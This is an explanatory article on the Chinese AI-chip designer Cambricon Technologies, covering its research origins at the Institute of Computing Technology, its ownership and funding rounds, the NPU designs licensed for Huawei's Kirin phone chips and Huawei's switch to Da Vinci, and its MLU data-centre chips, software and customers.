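# Cambricon Technologies: its origin in the Institute of Computing Technology, the Huawei Kirin licence, the MLU chips and the 2020 listing

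## How a research project at the Institute of Computing Technology became a company

Cambricon Technologies is a Beijing company that designs processors for artificial intelligence and pays other firms to manufacture them. Chen Tianshi, a computer scientist at the Institute of Computing Technology (ICT), founded it in March 2016 with the institute's asset-management company. ICT is a state research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS). At first, most of Cambricon's revenue came from licensing its processor design to Huawei, which built it into its phone chips. Cambricon later turned to chips for data centres, and it listed in Shanghai in July 2020 while still losing money. Its first full year of profit was 2025, according to its annual report for that year (*2025年年度报告*).

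The research behind the company came from a group in which Chen Tianshi worked with his elder brother, Chen Yunji, a processor designer. According to Chen Yunji's staff page at the Institute of Computing Technology (ICT), *Yunji Chen*, he was born in 1983, entered ICT as a doctoral student in 2002 and worked for more than ten years on the institute's general-purpose processor, Godson (also called Loongson). He was a chief architect of its third generation and has been a full professor since 2012. Chen Tianshi, who is two years younger, had a background in AI. He took a first degree in mathematics and a doctorate in computer science, and the early papers listed on his staff page, *Tianshi Chen*, are mostly about evolutionary algorithms, which search for good solutions by selection and random variation. He joined his brother at ICT in 2010.

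### Why neural networks suit a processor of their own

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a stored weight, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. Training sets the weights from example data, and inference runs the finished network on new inputs. Nearly all the work in both is multiplication and addition.

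An ordinary processor can do this, but it wastes energy. Every instruction has a fixed energy overhead, which was about 125 picojoules in one 90-nanometre processor, while an 8-bit addition itself took at most half a picojoule. A neural processing unit (NPU) is designed specially for neural networks and avoids most of that overhead by giving up generality. The South China Morning Post's *The brothers behind Cambricon, the chip start-up powering China's AI ambitions* repeats Chen Yunji's comparison of general-purpose processors to Swiss Army knives and deep-learning processors to kitchen knives.

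Efficient arithmetic does not help much if the chip has to wait for data from memory. *DianNao* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a layer with 8,192 inputs and 256 outputs. The layer has about 2.1 million weights, and the chip uses each one once every time it runs the layer. At two bytes per weight, the chip must read about 4.2 megabytes from memory to do 2.1 million multiplications. Designers of earlier accelerators had mostly concentrated on the multiplications and ignored this memory traffic.

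The DianNao measurements support the common claim that most of the energy in neural-network computing goes into moving data, but only for the accelerator. In the conventional core that the team used for comparison, about two thirds of the energy went into computation and one third into memory. The new design reduced the energy used for arithmetic so much that main memory accounted for most of what remained.

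### DianNao and the Cambricon instruction set

DianNao, Chinese for "computer", was a joint project of ICT and Inria, the French national computer science institute, where the processor researcher Olivier Temam worked. The design has an arithmetic block and three small memories for inputs, outputs and weights. The arithmetic block processes 16 neurons at a time with 16 weights each, so it has 256 multipliers, followed by 16 trees of adders and a stage that approximates the activation curve with short straight lines. The chip loads a portion of the inputs, reuses it for successive sets of 16 neurons, and keeps the partial sums nearby, which greatly reduces main memory accesses. The team also used 16-bit fixed-point numbers instead of 32-bit floating-point ones. This made each multiplier about six times smaller and raised the error rate on a standard test of handwritten digits only from 3.1%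 to 3.4%.

The accelerator's published performance was 452 billion operations a second, with an area of 3.02 square millimetres and a power draw of 485 milliwatts, excluding main memory. The paper's inputs of 496 operations per cycle and 0.98 gigahertz multiply to 486 billion operations a second, so one of the figures is slightly off. On ten layers from then-recent networks, the accelerator was on average 118 times faster than a conventional 2-gigahertz core with a 128-bit vector unit, and used 21 times less energy with main memory included.

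These ratios are high partly because the baseline was weak. The conventional core performed about two operations per cycle on the main layer types, out of a possible eight, partly because it lacked a prefetcher, the circuit that fetches data before the program needs it. On one small layer the speed-up was only 2.2 times. The numbers also came from simulation and a finished layout, since the team had not yet had a chip made. DianNao did only inference, because Chen and colleagues considered training a small market and put it off.

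Three more designs followed, and *Diannao Family*, the team's later overview, presents them largely as further attempts to solve the memory problem. DaDianNao put 36 megabytes of dense memory on each chip and spread a neural network over as many as 64 chips, so it needed no main memory. ShiDianNao also did without main memory, but on a small scale for image recognition. It drew 320 milliwatts and was 60 times as energy-efficient as DianNao. PuDianNao was more general and ran seven machine-learning techniques, including deep neural networks.

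The family lacked a flexible programming method. DianNao's instructions described steps in three fixed types of layer, and the team had written a separate code generator for each. *Cambricon: An Instruction Set Architecture for Neural Networks* (2016), whose first author was Liu Shaoli, introduced a more general instruction set, the list of commands a processor can execute. Its commands work on single numbers, vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (tables of numbers). A programmer can write a layer as a matrix multiplied by a vector, plus another vector, followed by the curve. One instruction can start thousands of multiplications, so its fixed overhead is small relative to the work done, and programmers can create new kinds of layer by recombining the same commands. The company took its name and that of its processors from this line of work.

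Accounts differ on when the research began. Chen Yunji, Li Ling, Li Wei and colleagues (2020), in slides for a university course, date it from 2007. The brothers' selected publications include nothing on neural-network hardware before 2012, and Chen Tianshi says the DianNao project ran from 2012 until it officially closed in 2014. The 2007 date may mark the start of an interest, since the documented designs are from the later years.

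The amount CAS contributed is also hard to establish. DianNao acknowledges a grant from the Academy's Strategic Priority Research Program, along with support from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the state's 863 technology programme, French research grants and two American companies, through a Google faculty award and an Intel research institute, but it gives no amounts. Any round figure for "the CAS investment" in the research therefore needs better evidence than the papers provide.

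### The founding agreement and the two brothers

Newspaper profiles usually credit two brothers with founding the company. The South China Morning Post does so, as does The Wire China's September 2025 profile, *Cambricon Technologies Corporation Limited*, which adds that Chen Yunji is still a professor at ICT.

Cambricon's final listing prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2020), however, starts the company's history with an investment agreement of 1 February 2016. Chen Tianshi subscribed 630,000 yuan for 70%, and Zhongke Suanyuan, an asset-management company wholly owned by ICT, subscribed 270,000 yuan for 30%. Chen Yunji was not a party to the agreement and is not listed in any of the shareholder tables up to the listing, in which Chen Tianshi is the only individual.

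The elder brother, Chen Yunji, also held no senior post at Cambricon when it listed. He was a serving ICT professor throughout, and although some serving ICT staff worked part-time at the company, according to the prospectus none of them was a director, supervisor, executive or core technical employee. His staff page lists no company job. His contribution was scientific. He co-wrote the DianNao papers and the instruction-set paper, leads the institute's neural-processor laboratory, and supervised the doctorate of Liu Shaoli, who became one of Cambricon's top executives. It is fair to call him a co-founder in the sense that he helped create the technology, but not in the sense that he set up or owned the company.

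### What passed from institute to company

A research spin-off is a company set up to sell the results of an institute's research. How much of a spin-off it is depends on the people, patents, money and shares that pass between it and the institute.

Staff clearly moved from ICT to the company, though slowly. Chen Tianshi was both a state researcher and Cambricon's chief executive for two years before going on entrepreneurial leave in April 2018. He remained an ICT employee until September 2019, three and a half years after founding the company. Liu Shaoli and Liu Daofu, the first author of the PuDianNao paper, both became deputy general managers. By the end of 2019, part-time ICT staff had fallen to about 3.97% of Cambricon's research and development workforce.

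ICT gave Cambricon a perpetual, exclusive licence to its patents on "intelligent processors and related software and hardware systems". Cambricon stated that these patents do not involve its core technology and that it had used only one group of them in products, covering how a processor transfers data. But it used that group in the 1A and 1H phone designs and in the Siyuan 100, its first data-centre chip.

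The 1A and 1H were processor IP, finished designs delivered as code and documents that another firm pays to build into its own chip. In a phone, that chip is a system on a chip (SoC), which combines the main processor, graphics, modem and other blocks on one piece of silicon. Licensing such designs, chiefly to Huawei, brought in about 99% of Cambricon's main business revenue in 2017 and more than 99% in 2018. The institute's patents may have been peripheral to the technology, as the company maintains, but nearly everything it sold in those two years used them. Cambricon has since become less dependent on the institute in at least one respect, as its own granted patents rose from 65 in February 2020 to 1,734 at the end of 2025.

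Cambricon also commissioned ICT, under an ordinary development contract, to help write code for BANG, the programming language for its chips. The company led the project, kept developing the language afterwards and has the right to use all of ICT's deliverables in its commercial products.

ICT invested only 270,000 yuan for its 30% stake. All the founding contributions were in cash, so the institute did not formally receive its shares as payment for patents. ICT may or may not have got a good price for a perpetual licence and its researchers' time, but the shares became very valuable. ICT had also signed the cooperation agreement behind the Hengqin computing project, which provided 61% of Cambricon's revenue in 2019.

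### Funding rounds and the institute's share

Cambricon's substantial funding came from outside investors. In August 2016, three of them together paid 50 million yuan for 10.42% of the company, valuing it at about 480 million yuan. In September 2019, one fund paid 800 million yuan for 3.61%, which implied a valuation of about 22 billion yuan, some 46 times the 2016 figure.

The table follows the capital increases in the prospectus. The implied values use the price that new outside investors paid, though some earlier investors paid less.

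| Date registered | Money raised (million yuan) | Implied value (yuan) | ICT's share | Chen Tianshi's own share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 (founding) | 0.9 | – | 30.00% | 70.00% |
| August 2016 | 50 | 480 million | 26.88% | 53.75% |
| January 2018 | 200 | 4.5 billion | 25.66% | 51.32% |
| July 2018 | 319 | 4.8 billion | 23.94% | 47.87% |
| October 2018 (staff partnership) | 148 | – | 23.22% | 46.44% |
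| January 2019 | 2,383 | 15.6 billion | 19.61% | 39.23% |
| September 2019 | 1,550 | 22 billion | 18.24% | 33.19% |

In June 2018 the South China Morning Post, citing the company, reported a valuation of US$2.5 billion, a figure that often appears in the press. The July 2018 increase in the table implies less than a third of that. The January 2019 increase implies roughly US$2.4 billion, so the company had probably announced that round half a year before registering it.

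ICT's share fell from 30% to 18.24%, although the institute sold nothing. Its holding through Zhongke Suanyuan stayed at 270,000 yuan of registered capital while the company's total grew from 900,000 to 1,480,134 yuan. The same growth diluted Chen Tianshi's share, which fell further because he passed some of his stake to a staff partnership and sold a little to an investor.

The new shares issued at the listing reduced ICT's stake to 16.4%, worth about 4.2 billion yuan at the issue price of 64.39 yuan. The latest figure is 15.56%, or 97,847,884 shares, on 30 September 2026, according to Cambricon's third-quarter report, *2026年第三季度报告* (2026). That is exactly 1.49 times the number of shares ICT held before the listing, because a bonus issue in May 2026 gave shareholders 4.9 new shares for every ten. The institute's holding therefore shows no net sale in the more than six years since the listing.

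### Is Cambricon state-owned?

Some descriptions call Cambricon a state-owned company, and there is some basis for this. ICT belongs to the state, and the third-quarter report classes Zhongke Suanyuan as a "state-owned legal person". Before the listing, ICT approved every capital increase under a procedure for state shareholders. State money also came from a fund of the State Development and Investment Corporation, a state holding company. That fund and an associated fund together held 7.35% of Cambricon before the listing.

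The prospectus, however, identifies Chen Tianshi as both controlling shareholder and actual controller, based on the votes he controlled. Before the listing he held 33.19% directly and ran the Aixi partnership, a vehicle for staff shares, which held another 8.51%. His combined 41.70% compared with 18.24% for ICT, or 25.59% with the two funds added. In September 2026 Chen and the partnership held 35.58%, and ICT held 15.56%. The Hurun Research Institute, which compiles business rankings, included Cambricon in a 2020 list of private chip designers.

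The company is therefore not state-owned, although its second-largest shareholder is. Chen controls it, but he has lacked an absolute majority since January 2019, when a capital increase reduced his and the partnership's combined stake to 45.77%. It had been 54.18% in October 2018.

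## The processor design in Huawei's Kirin phones, and Huawei's switch to its own

Cambricon's first large customer was HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, which used Cambricon's designs in two generations of flagship phone chips. Cambricon neither made nor sold a chip for these phones, so Wu is slightly wrong to call it "the AI chip manufacturer behind Huawei's smartphones" in *Huawei’s previous partner Cambricon to become China’s first AI chip stock*.

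Cambricon delivered processor IP, namely the Cambricon-1A, introduced in 2016, and the Cambricon-1H, from 2017. HiSilicon's engineers placed the design in the layout of their own SoC. HiSilicon has no factories, so it paid an outside manufacturer to produce the complete chip. Phone makers prefer a block inside the SoC to a separate AI chip because it saves power and money. Cambricon's designs were not tied to one manufacturing process, so a customer could use them in successive generations of chips.

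Companies that license out processor designs usually charge a fixed fee, then a royalty on each chip the customer sells. The royalty is either a set sum or a percentage of the chip's price. Cambricon collected the fixed fee in stages, after the customer had accepted the technology and before chips shipped. It collected the royalty at the end of each quarter, at rates that depended on how many chips the customer had sold in total.

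### The Kirin 970 and the Kirin 980

The Kirin 970, which Huawei launched in September 2017, contained the Cambricon-1A. Huawei used the chip in the Mate 10 and then the P20. Its 2018 successor, the Kirin 980, contained a dual-core version of the Cambricon-1H and went into the Mate 20 and the P30. In both chips, the neural processing unit did only inference, for tasks such as recognising what was in a photograph, processing speech and translating text.

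Neither company advertised the connection much. Huawei's slogan for the Kirin 970, "the world's first smartphone AI computing platform with a dedicated NPU", did not name the NPU's designer. Cambricon's prospectus confirms that this NPU was the 1A, but its product descriptions identify the phone chip's maker only as a well-known Chinese company. The customer tables make the connection clear, since HiSilicon was the only licensee in 2017 and accounted for 98% of licence revenue in 2018.

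At a clock rate of 1 gigahertz, the 1A has a peak speed of 0.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That is about 500 operations per clock cycle, or 250 multiplications each followed by an addition, which is close to the 256 multipliers in DianNao. Cambricon also gives a "sparse equivalent" peak of 2 trillion. Many weights in a trained network can be set to zero with little loss of accuracy, and the processor can skip multiplications by zero. The 2 trillion figure includes the skipped operations, so it applies only to networks in which about three quarters of the multiplications can be skipped.

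Huawei claimed, in publicity that Cambricon repeats, that the Kirin 970 handled AI tasks with more than 25 times the speed and 50 times the energy efficiency of four conventional processor cores. Together, these ratios mean that the NPU drew about half as much power as the four cores. The phone's graphics processor would have been a harder test than the main processor's cores because it is better at parallel arithmetic.

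Huawei also reported that a phone with the Kirin 970 could recognise 2,005 images a minute, or one every 30 milliseconds. Cambricon does not name the network used for this test, but states elsewhere that flagship phones could run AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, in a few hundred microseconds. The test therefore probably used a much larger network or included work outside the NPU.

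The Kirin 980, with two 1H cores, processed 4,500 images a minute, 2.2 times as many as the Kirin 970 with its single 1A core. Most of that gain probably came from the second core, because 2,250 images per core is only 12% more than the 1A processed. The other main improvement was 8-bit arithmetic, which each 1H core could perform at up to 1 trillion operations a second. Cambricon estimated the 1H's efficiency at 4 trillion operations a second per watt in a 7-nanometre process, compared with 2 trillion for the 1A.

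### How Da Vinci works

Huawei replaced these designs with its own architecture, Da Vinci. The fullest description is a conference talk by Huawei engineers, Liao, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *DaVinci*. Each Da Vinci core has three kinds of arithmetic unit:

- The cube unit multiplies matrices. In the largest version, it takes two tables of 16 by 16 numbers and multiplies them in one clock cycle. The result has 256 entries, each the sum of 16 products, so the unit does 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 multiply-adds.
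- The vector unit works on rows of numbers, 128 at a time at 16-bit precision. It handles steps that are not matrix multiplications, such as applying the activation function to a layer's results.
- The scalar unit works on single numbers. It runs the program's loops, calculates memory addresses and hands out instructions to the rest of the core.

The cube unit does most of the computation because it needs little data for the amount of arithmetic it performs. Two 16-by-16 tables contain 512 numbers, and multiplying them takes 4,096 multiply-adds. The unit is also compact for its speed. In the Ascend 910, Huawei's chip for training in data centres, each cube unit occupies about twice the area of the vector unit beside it, but its peak speed is more than 60 times as high.

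Data pass through progressively smaller and faster memories to reach the cube unit. They first enter the core's 1-megabyte buffer. A transfer engine then moves portions into two 64-kilobyte buffers, one for each input table, and rearranges image data into matrix form in transit. The path for image data is four times as wide as the path for weights, because a layer usually has many more image positions than output channels. The cube unit's results go to the vector unit and then to another buffer, from which they can leave the core or be processed again.

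The transfer engine, the cube unit and the vector unit each have their own instruction queue, so they can work on different parts of a task at the same time. The programmer or the compiler has to insert signals wherever one unit must wait for another.

These buffers address the same problem DianNao's designers faced in 2014. Liao and colleagues calculated that the arithmetic units of a chip like the Ascend 910 could use 2,048 terabytes of data a second, while main memory supplies about one. The chip can approach its peak speed only if it uses each number it fetches from main memory about 2,000 times.

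The peak speed follows from the number of units and the clock rate. Engineers count a multiply-add as two operations, so a core that does 4,096 multiply-adds per cycle does 8,192 operations. At an assumed clock rate of 1 gigahertz, or a billion cycles a second, one core does about 8.2 trillion operations a second. The Ascend 910 has 32 cores, which gives 262 trillion. Huawei's official figure is 256 trillion, so either the real clock rate was slightly lower or Huawei rounded each core down to 8 trillion.

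Peak figures also depend on how a company counts. Huawei reported an 80-trillion increase for the later Ascend 910B. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributed half of the increase to a faster clock and a quarter to an extra vector unit in each core. The remaining quarter seemed to come from a change in how Huawei calculated the figure.

Huawei scales the architecture by changing both the size and the number of cores. The "Max" core does 8,192 operations per cycle, the "Lite" core 4,096 and the "Tiny" core 512. Phones use the Lite core, and the Tiny core is for wearable devices. Programs for all three can share the same basic tools. Slides for compiler developers (Huawei, 2026) still describe the same division of work among cube, vector and scalar units in the Atlas 950, a recent data-centre system.

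Cambricon's own processors are similarly divided into tensor units for the heavy multiplication, a vector unit and a conventional arithmetic unit. This similarity alone is weak evidence of copying, because a designer who starts from the mix of operations in a neural network could easily arrive at the same plan.

### When the switch happened

Huawei announced its Ascend series of AI chips, which used its own architecture, in Shanghai on 10 October 2018 (Huawei, 2018). The Kirin 980 was then new, and Huawei's flagship phones still used Cambricon's architecture.

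The first Kirin chip with a Da Vinci NPU was the Kirin 810, a mid-range model released in June 2019, according to *How Huawei’s Da Vinci Architecture Powers Next‑Gen AI on the Kirin 810*, a technical article on the developer site BestHub. The evidence is firmer for the Kirin 990, the flagship released that September, because Huawei (2020) states in its slides that the chip contains the Lite version of Da Vinci. When the Kirin 990 launched, the hardware review site AnandTech noted that Huawei's flagship Kirin goes into every major Huawei and Honor phone for the next year, so the switch ended Cambricon's place in new flagships.

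The payments suggest that the contract did not end in 2018. The table gives Cambricon's licence revenue in millions of yuan.

| Period | From HiSilicon | HiSilicon's share of Cambricon's total revenue | From all licensees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.71 | 98% | 7.71 |
| 2018 | 114.26 | 98% | 116.66 |
| 2019 | 63.66 | 14% | 68.77 |
| First half of 2020 (company forecast) | – | – | 5.0–5.5 |

HiSilicon's payments to Cambricon fell by 44% in 2019. Its share of Cambricon's revenue fell much further, from 98% to 14%, because total revenue almost quadrupled as Cambricon began selling data-centre products. Cambricon says licence revenue fell because HiSilicon had chosen to develop its own design and made no new agreement, and because Cambricon had delivered its designs during 2018, so less was due in fixed fees in 2019. Much of the 2019 money was therefore probably royalties on phones with the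 older chips.

The timing within the year supports this. Cambricon expected licence revenue in the first half of 2020 to be 83% to 84% lower than a year earlier, which puts the first half of 2019 at about 32 million yuan. That leaves about 37 million for the second half, so licence revenue was still rising slightly after the Kirin 810 came out. The sharp fall came at the turn of the year, soon after the Kirin 990 replaced the Kirin 980 in new flagships. Cambricon described its 2020 income from HiSilicon as much lower, which suggests that it still received some.

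Huawei had decided by 2018 to use its own design and put it into phones in 2019, while Cambricon continued to earn income from the old licences into 2020. The prospectus says in one place that HiSilicon "terminated" the cooperation, but its fuller account is that the two companies made no new agreement.

### What Huawei paid per phone

HiSilicon paid Cambricon 185.6 million yuan over the three years. Cambricon claims its designs went into more than 100 million phones and other devices, which works out at less than 1.9 yuan per device.

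This average is only a rough guide to the price. It combines fixed fees and royalties, so it is not the royalty rate. The payments come from HiSilicon alone and stop at the end of 2019, while the device count runs to July 2020 and includes other licensees' products. Adding the other licensees' payments and the top of the forecast range for early 2020 raises the total to about 199 million yuan, still under 2 yuan per device. The true average may be lower, because "more than 100 million" is a minimum device count.

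### Why Huawei switched

Huawei's payments to Cambricon were small relative to its budget, which weakens the most obvious explanation for the switch, that Huawei wanted to save money. According to press reports that Cambricon cites, HiSilicon spent about US$2.44 billion on research and development in 2019. Its payments to Cambricon that year were roughly US$9 million, less than half a percent of that spending. Designing and maintaining its own processor architecture must have cost Huawei much more than the licence, at least at first. The switch would have saved money only if Huawei spread the expense over many products.

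Huawei may not have needed to leave Cambricon to get a faster phone processor. Its Da Vinci Lite core does about eight times as many 16-bit operations per cycle as Cambricon's earlier 1A, but in 2018 Cambricon brought out a third design, the 1M, which could do up to 8 trillion 8-bit operations a second at 1 gigahertz. The Lite core would reach 8.2 trillion at the same clock rate if it doubles its speed at 8 bits, as the Max core does. Real performance may have differed, and HiSilicon's engineers would have known more about that than the published figures show.

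Huawei's own statements describe a single architecture for all uses. In October 2018 it presented Ascend as the first series of AI designs and chips for a full range of scenarios. The Chinese news site 环球网 reported that in August 2019 Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, promised more AI processors for uses from cars to data centres, and computing power that would be more plentiful, cheaper and better suited to each use. Liao and colleagues also presented Da Vinci as a single design for uses whose computing needs differ about a millionfold. These statements are marketing as well as reasons, and none directly explains the decision about Cambricon. They are consistent with the products, though, since the phone chips and the Ascend chips share an architecture.

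Outside commentators focused on Huawei's larger rivals. Tractica's *Huawei Goes All-In with Full Stack AI, Competing Head-to-Head with Google* (2018) treated Huawei's strategy as a challenge to Google, and ServeTheHome's *Huawei Ascend 910 Provides a NVIDIA AI Training Alternative* treated the Da Vinci core as a challenge to Nvidia. ServeTheHome also reported that Huawei expected to sell millions of devices with Da Vinci cores within a year. An in-house design is much easier to justify at that volume.

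Rivalry with Cambricon may have played a part. Cambricon launched its first data-centre chip in 2018, the year Huawei announced Ascend, and its prospectus describes HiSilicon as a direct competitor in phones, data centres and the devices in between. If Huawei had built its whole range on Cambricon's architecture, it would have depended on a competitor for the core of its AI business. It would also have had to fit its phone chips, which change about once a year, to a small supplier's schedule. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference, as Huawei has not given it.

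The best-supported explanation for the switch is that Huawei wanted one architecture across its products, which also makes sense of the other explanations. A licence for phones alone was cheap, but owning a design became more valuable once Huawei wanted to use the same one in its servers, cars and cameras. It could then easily use that design in its phones too.

### Why no other phone maker took Huawei's place

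Cambricon's prospectus cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the share of smartphones with AI applications would rise from under 10% in 2017 to 80% in 2022. But a licence for processor IP is only useful to a company that designs its own SoC, and most phone makers do not. The well-known Chinese brands mostly bought finished chips and had not yet used their own SoCs on a large scale, so their chip suppliers decided on the NPU.

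Few of those suppliers were available as customers. Only a few Chinese companies designed mid-range or high-end chips for such devices, and fewer still sold them in volume. Qualcomm and MediaTek, two of the biggest phone-chip suppliers, were developing their own AI processors. Most other SoC makers did not yet need as much computing power as the largest version of the 1M offered.

Cambricon also faced competition for the customers that remained. ARM, the British company whose processor designs are in most phones, had begun to license NPUs. Its Ethos-N77 had half the peak speed of the largest 1M but the same stated efficiency, 5 trillion operations a second per watt. Cambricon acknowledged that ARM had a clear advantage in reputation and customer relationships. Two other established licensors, CEVA of Israel and Cadence of the United States, sold competing designs developed from signal processors.

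Cambricon had some other licensees. The Chinese chip designer Spreadtrum used its IP in the T710, an SoC from a joint research project. In 2018 the only licence revenue from outside Huawei came from two small customers, Hangzhou Boya Hongtu and Xiamen Xingchen, which together paid 2.4 million yuan, about 2% of what HiSilicon paid. In 2019 licensees other than HiSilicon paid a total of 5.1 million yuan. Cambricon still listed processor IP for devices among its main products in its 2024 accounts.

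## The MLU cloud chips and the customers who bought them

Data-centre products provided 84% of Cambricon's revenue in 2019, the first year it sold them in volume. Only about a fifth of that data-centre revenue came from chips and the cards that carry them. The chips are called MLU, or Siyuan in Chinese.

### Chips, cards and clusters

Cambricon designs its chips and, at the time of its listing, paid the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to produce them on silicon wafers. Packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor then enclosed and tested the chips. A board maker mounts the chip on an accelerator card with memory and other parts, and the card plugs into a server. Server makers test a card for stability, speed and power use before adopting it in volume.

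Some customers buy cards and fit them into computers they already have. Others pay Cambricon to design and deliver a whole computing cluster, which combines servers with storage, network equipment and management software. Other companies supply much of the hardware in these clusters.

The price of a cluster therefore covers much more than chips. In 2019 Cambricon received 78.9 million yuan for chips and cards and 296.2 million for clusters. It spent 152.2 million on servers, computers and similar equipment for clusters and for its own research. If all that equipment had gone into the clusters, it would have cost about half of what customers paid for them.

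Cambricon estimated that a cluster of MLU270 cards with a combined peak of 100,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second would draw about 100 kilowatts. The cluster would need about 780 cards, which would draw 55 kilowatts at 70 watts each. Ordinary processors, storage and the network would use the rest.

The categories have since changed. In its 2025 annual report, Cambricon describes clusters as a separate business but counts whole servers in its "cloud product line" along with chips and cards, so the later cloud figures are not purely chip revenue either.

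### From the MLU100 to the MLU370

The table gives the figures Cambricon published in July 2020 for its first three data-centre chips. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

| | MLU100 | MLU270 | MLU290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2018 | 2019 | Still in sample testing |
| Purpose | Inference | Inference and training | Mainly training |
| Manufacturing process | 16 nm | 16 nm | 7 nm |
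| 16-bit peak | 16 (floating-point) | 64 (integer) | Not yet published |
| 8-bit integer peak | 32 | 128 | Not yet published |
| 4-bit integer peak | – | 256 | Not yet published |
| Typical power | Under 75 W | Under 70 W | About 300 W |

Integers with few bits save energy because they need smaller circuits. To multiply two 8-bit integers, a simple multiplier combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, which takes 64 small steps. Two 16-bit integers take 256. Floating-point numbers carry an exponent, which the chip must process separately, and the chip must align two such numbers before adding them. Shorter numbers also use less memory, so the chip can fetch more of them each second.

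Storing weights as 8-bit integers introduces rounding errors. If a network's weights lie between −1 and 1, an 8-bit format can represent them as whole numbers from −127 to 127. A weight of 0.3 becomes 38, which stands for 0.2992. Inference usually tolerates errors of this size. Training is harder because it changes the weights in tiny steps that rounding can erase. Cambricon's training software therefore adjusts the number of bits as it runs, mixing 8-bit and 16-bit integers.

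Sources often list the MLU100 at 64 trillion 16-bit or 128 trillion 8-bit operations a second, much higher than the speeds in the table. These are sparse peaks, which count skipped multiplications, as with the phone designs. They are the totals for the chip's 32 cores, each with a sparse peak of 2 trillion 16-bit or 4 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

Without skipping, each core does 0.5 trillion 16-bit or 1 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the same as the version of the 1H phone processor that handles both formats. The MLU100's peak speed equalled that of 32 of these phone processors.

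The sparse figures also understate how much the next chip, the MLU270, improved on the MLU100. Both have an advertised 8-bit speed of 128 trillion operations per second, but the MLU100 reaches it only on networks with many zeros. On ordinary networks, the MLU270's peak is four times as high. Cambricon achieved this on the same manufacturing process, with 13% more silicon and slightly less power.

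Cambricon designed the MLU290 for training large networks, which takes many chips that must constantly exchange results. It therefore gave the MLU290 direct links to neighbouring chips and placed fast stacked memory beside the processor in the same package. The company expected volume revenue from it in 2021. The later MLU370 is the last data-centre chip in the product history in Cambricon's 2025 annual report. Cambricon also sells the MLU220, a small chip for devices such as factory controllers that process data on the spot, and has sold more than a million of them since 2019.

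On paper, the MLU270 was level with Nvidia's equivalent, the T4, which had a peak of 130 trillion 8-bit operations per second at the same 70 watts. The MLU290 faced harder competition. Nvidia released the A100, with a peak of 624 trillion, in May 2020, while Cambricon was still testing samples. Huawei's Ascend 910 offered 512 trillion. Nvidia had also bought Mellanox, the leading supplier of InfiniBand, a fast network technology that Cambricon used in its clusters. Nvidia's research budget in 2019 was US$2.83 billion, roughly 35 times Cambricon's.

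### How fast the MLU100 ran in practice

Liu, Leng and colleagues (2020), in *DLFusion*, measured how much of the MLU100's peak speed a user could obtain. The team, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, generated artificial network layers of many sizes, calculated the number of operations in each and timed them, first on one core and then on several. They compared the results with the roofline model, a standard estimate in which either arithmetic or memory sets the limit:

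attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

The MLU100's memory supplies 102.4 billion bytes a second. To reach 64 trillion operations a second, the chip must perform 625 operations for every byte it moves. A layer that uses each 16-bit weight only once performs about one operation per byte, so memory limits it to about 0.1 trillion operations a second.

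The measured speeds were well below what the model predicted, and layers with the same number of operations per byte ran at different speeds. Part of the gap is probably because Liu and colleagues used a peak of 64 trillion, the sparse figure, without mentioning sparsity. If their test layers contained few zeros, the real ceiling was 16 trillion. They also wrote that the MLU100 had a higher 16-bit peak than Nvidia's V100, but Cambricon's own comparison lists the V100 at 125 trillion.

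The amount of work in a layer had the largest effect. A single core needed about 18 billion operations at a time to reach its best speed. An average layer of ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, has 0.17 billion, and the whole network has 3.4 billion. Dividing such small layers among 32 cores leaves each core with too little work. ResNet-18 ran fastest on 4 cores, while VGG-19, which requires many more operations, ran fastest on 16.

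A programmer can help by fusing layers, which means processing several of them as one block. Each core then gets more work, and intermediate results stay on the chip. But each point in an image layer depends on a patch of the layer before it. Cores working on adjacent areas therefore repeat some of the same calculations, and fusing too many layers takes more time than it saves.

A network of 50 layers has about 8 × 10⁷⁵ possible combinations of fused blocks and core counts. The team wrote a program that picks a good one automatically. With its choices, five networks ran between 3.6 and 7.9 times as fast as untuned versions, and came within 10% of the best result from a much longer search. The untuned versions ran each layer separately on a single core, so even after tuning, the 32-core chip was at most about eight times as fast as one core.

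### Neuware and the cost of leaving Nvidia

Neuware is the software that connects AI programs to Cambricon's chips. Developers can use it at three levels. At the easiest level, they write in a common framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, and Neuware translates the standard operations. Below that, they can use a library of mathematical routines that Cambricon has optimised. If the library lacks a routine, they can write it in the company's BANG language, which a compiler turns into instructions for the chip.

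Cambricon promised that developers using Neuware could write a program once and run it everywhere, meaning on Cambricon's own products, from phone processors to data-centre cards. Moving a model from Nvidia's chips may require few changes if it uses only standard PyTorch operations, but many companies also have routines written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. They would have to rewrite and retune these, then check that the results were still accurate.

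Cambricon acknowledged in its prospectus that customers needed a long period of testing, adaptation and porting before they bought cards, and that the range of software and developers around Neuware was less complete than CUDA's. According to Liu and colleagues, the MLU100's development kit did not expose the chip's basic instructions and left outsiders only two main settings to tune, the number of cores and the fusion of layers.

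Developing system software is a large task for Cambricon. By the end of 2025, it had spent 2.5 billion yuan on its current system-software project, almost as much as the 2.9 billion it had spent on the corresponding project for data-centre chips.

### Who paid in 2019

Five customers provided 95% of Cambricon's revenue in 2019, and three of them bought clusters.

| Customer | Purchase | Million yuan | Share of revenue |
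|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce bureau of Hengqin New Area, Zhuhai | Cluster | 207.1 | 47% |
| Xi'an Fengdong Yixiang | Cluster | 81.1 | 18% |
| Sugon | Cards | 63.8 | 14% |
| HiSilicon | Processor licences | 63.7 | 14% |
| Shanghai centre for brain science | Cluster | 8.0 | 2% |

The Chinese server maker Sugon accounted for 80.94% of card sales. It was also a related party, meaning its ties to Cambricon were close enough to require disclosure. All other card buyers, including the server maker Inspur and the cloud company Kingsoft Cloud, together paid 15.0 million yuan.

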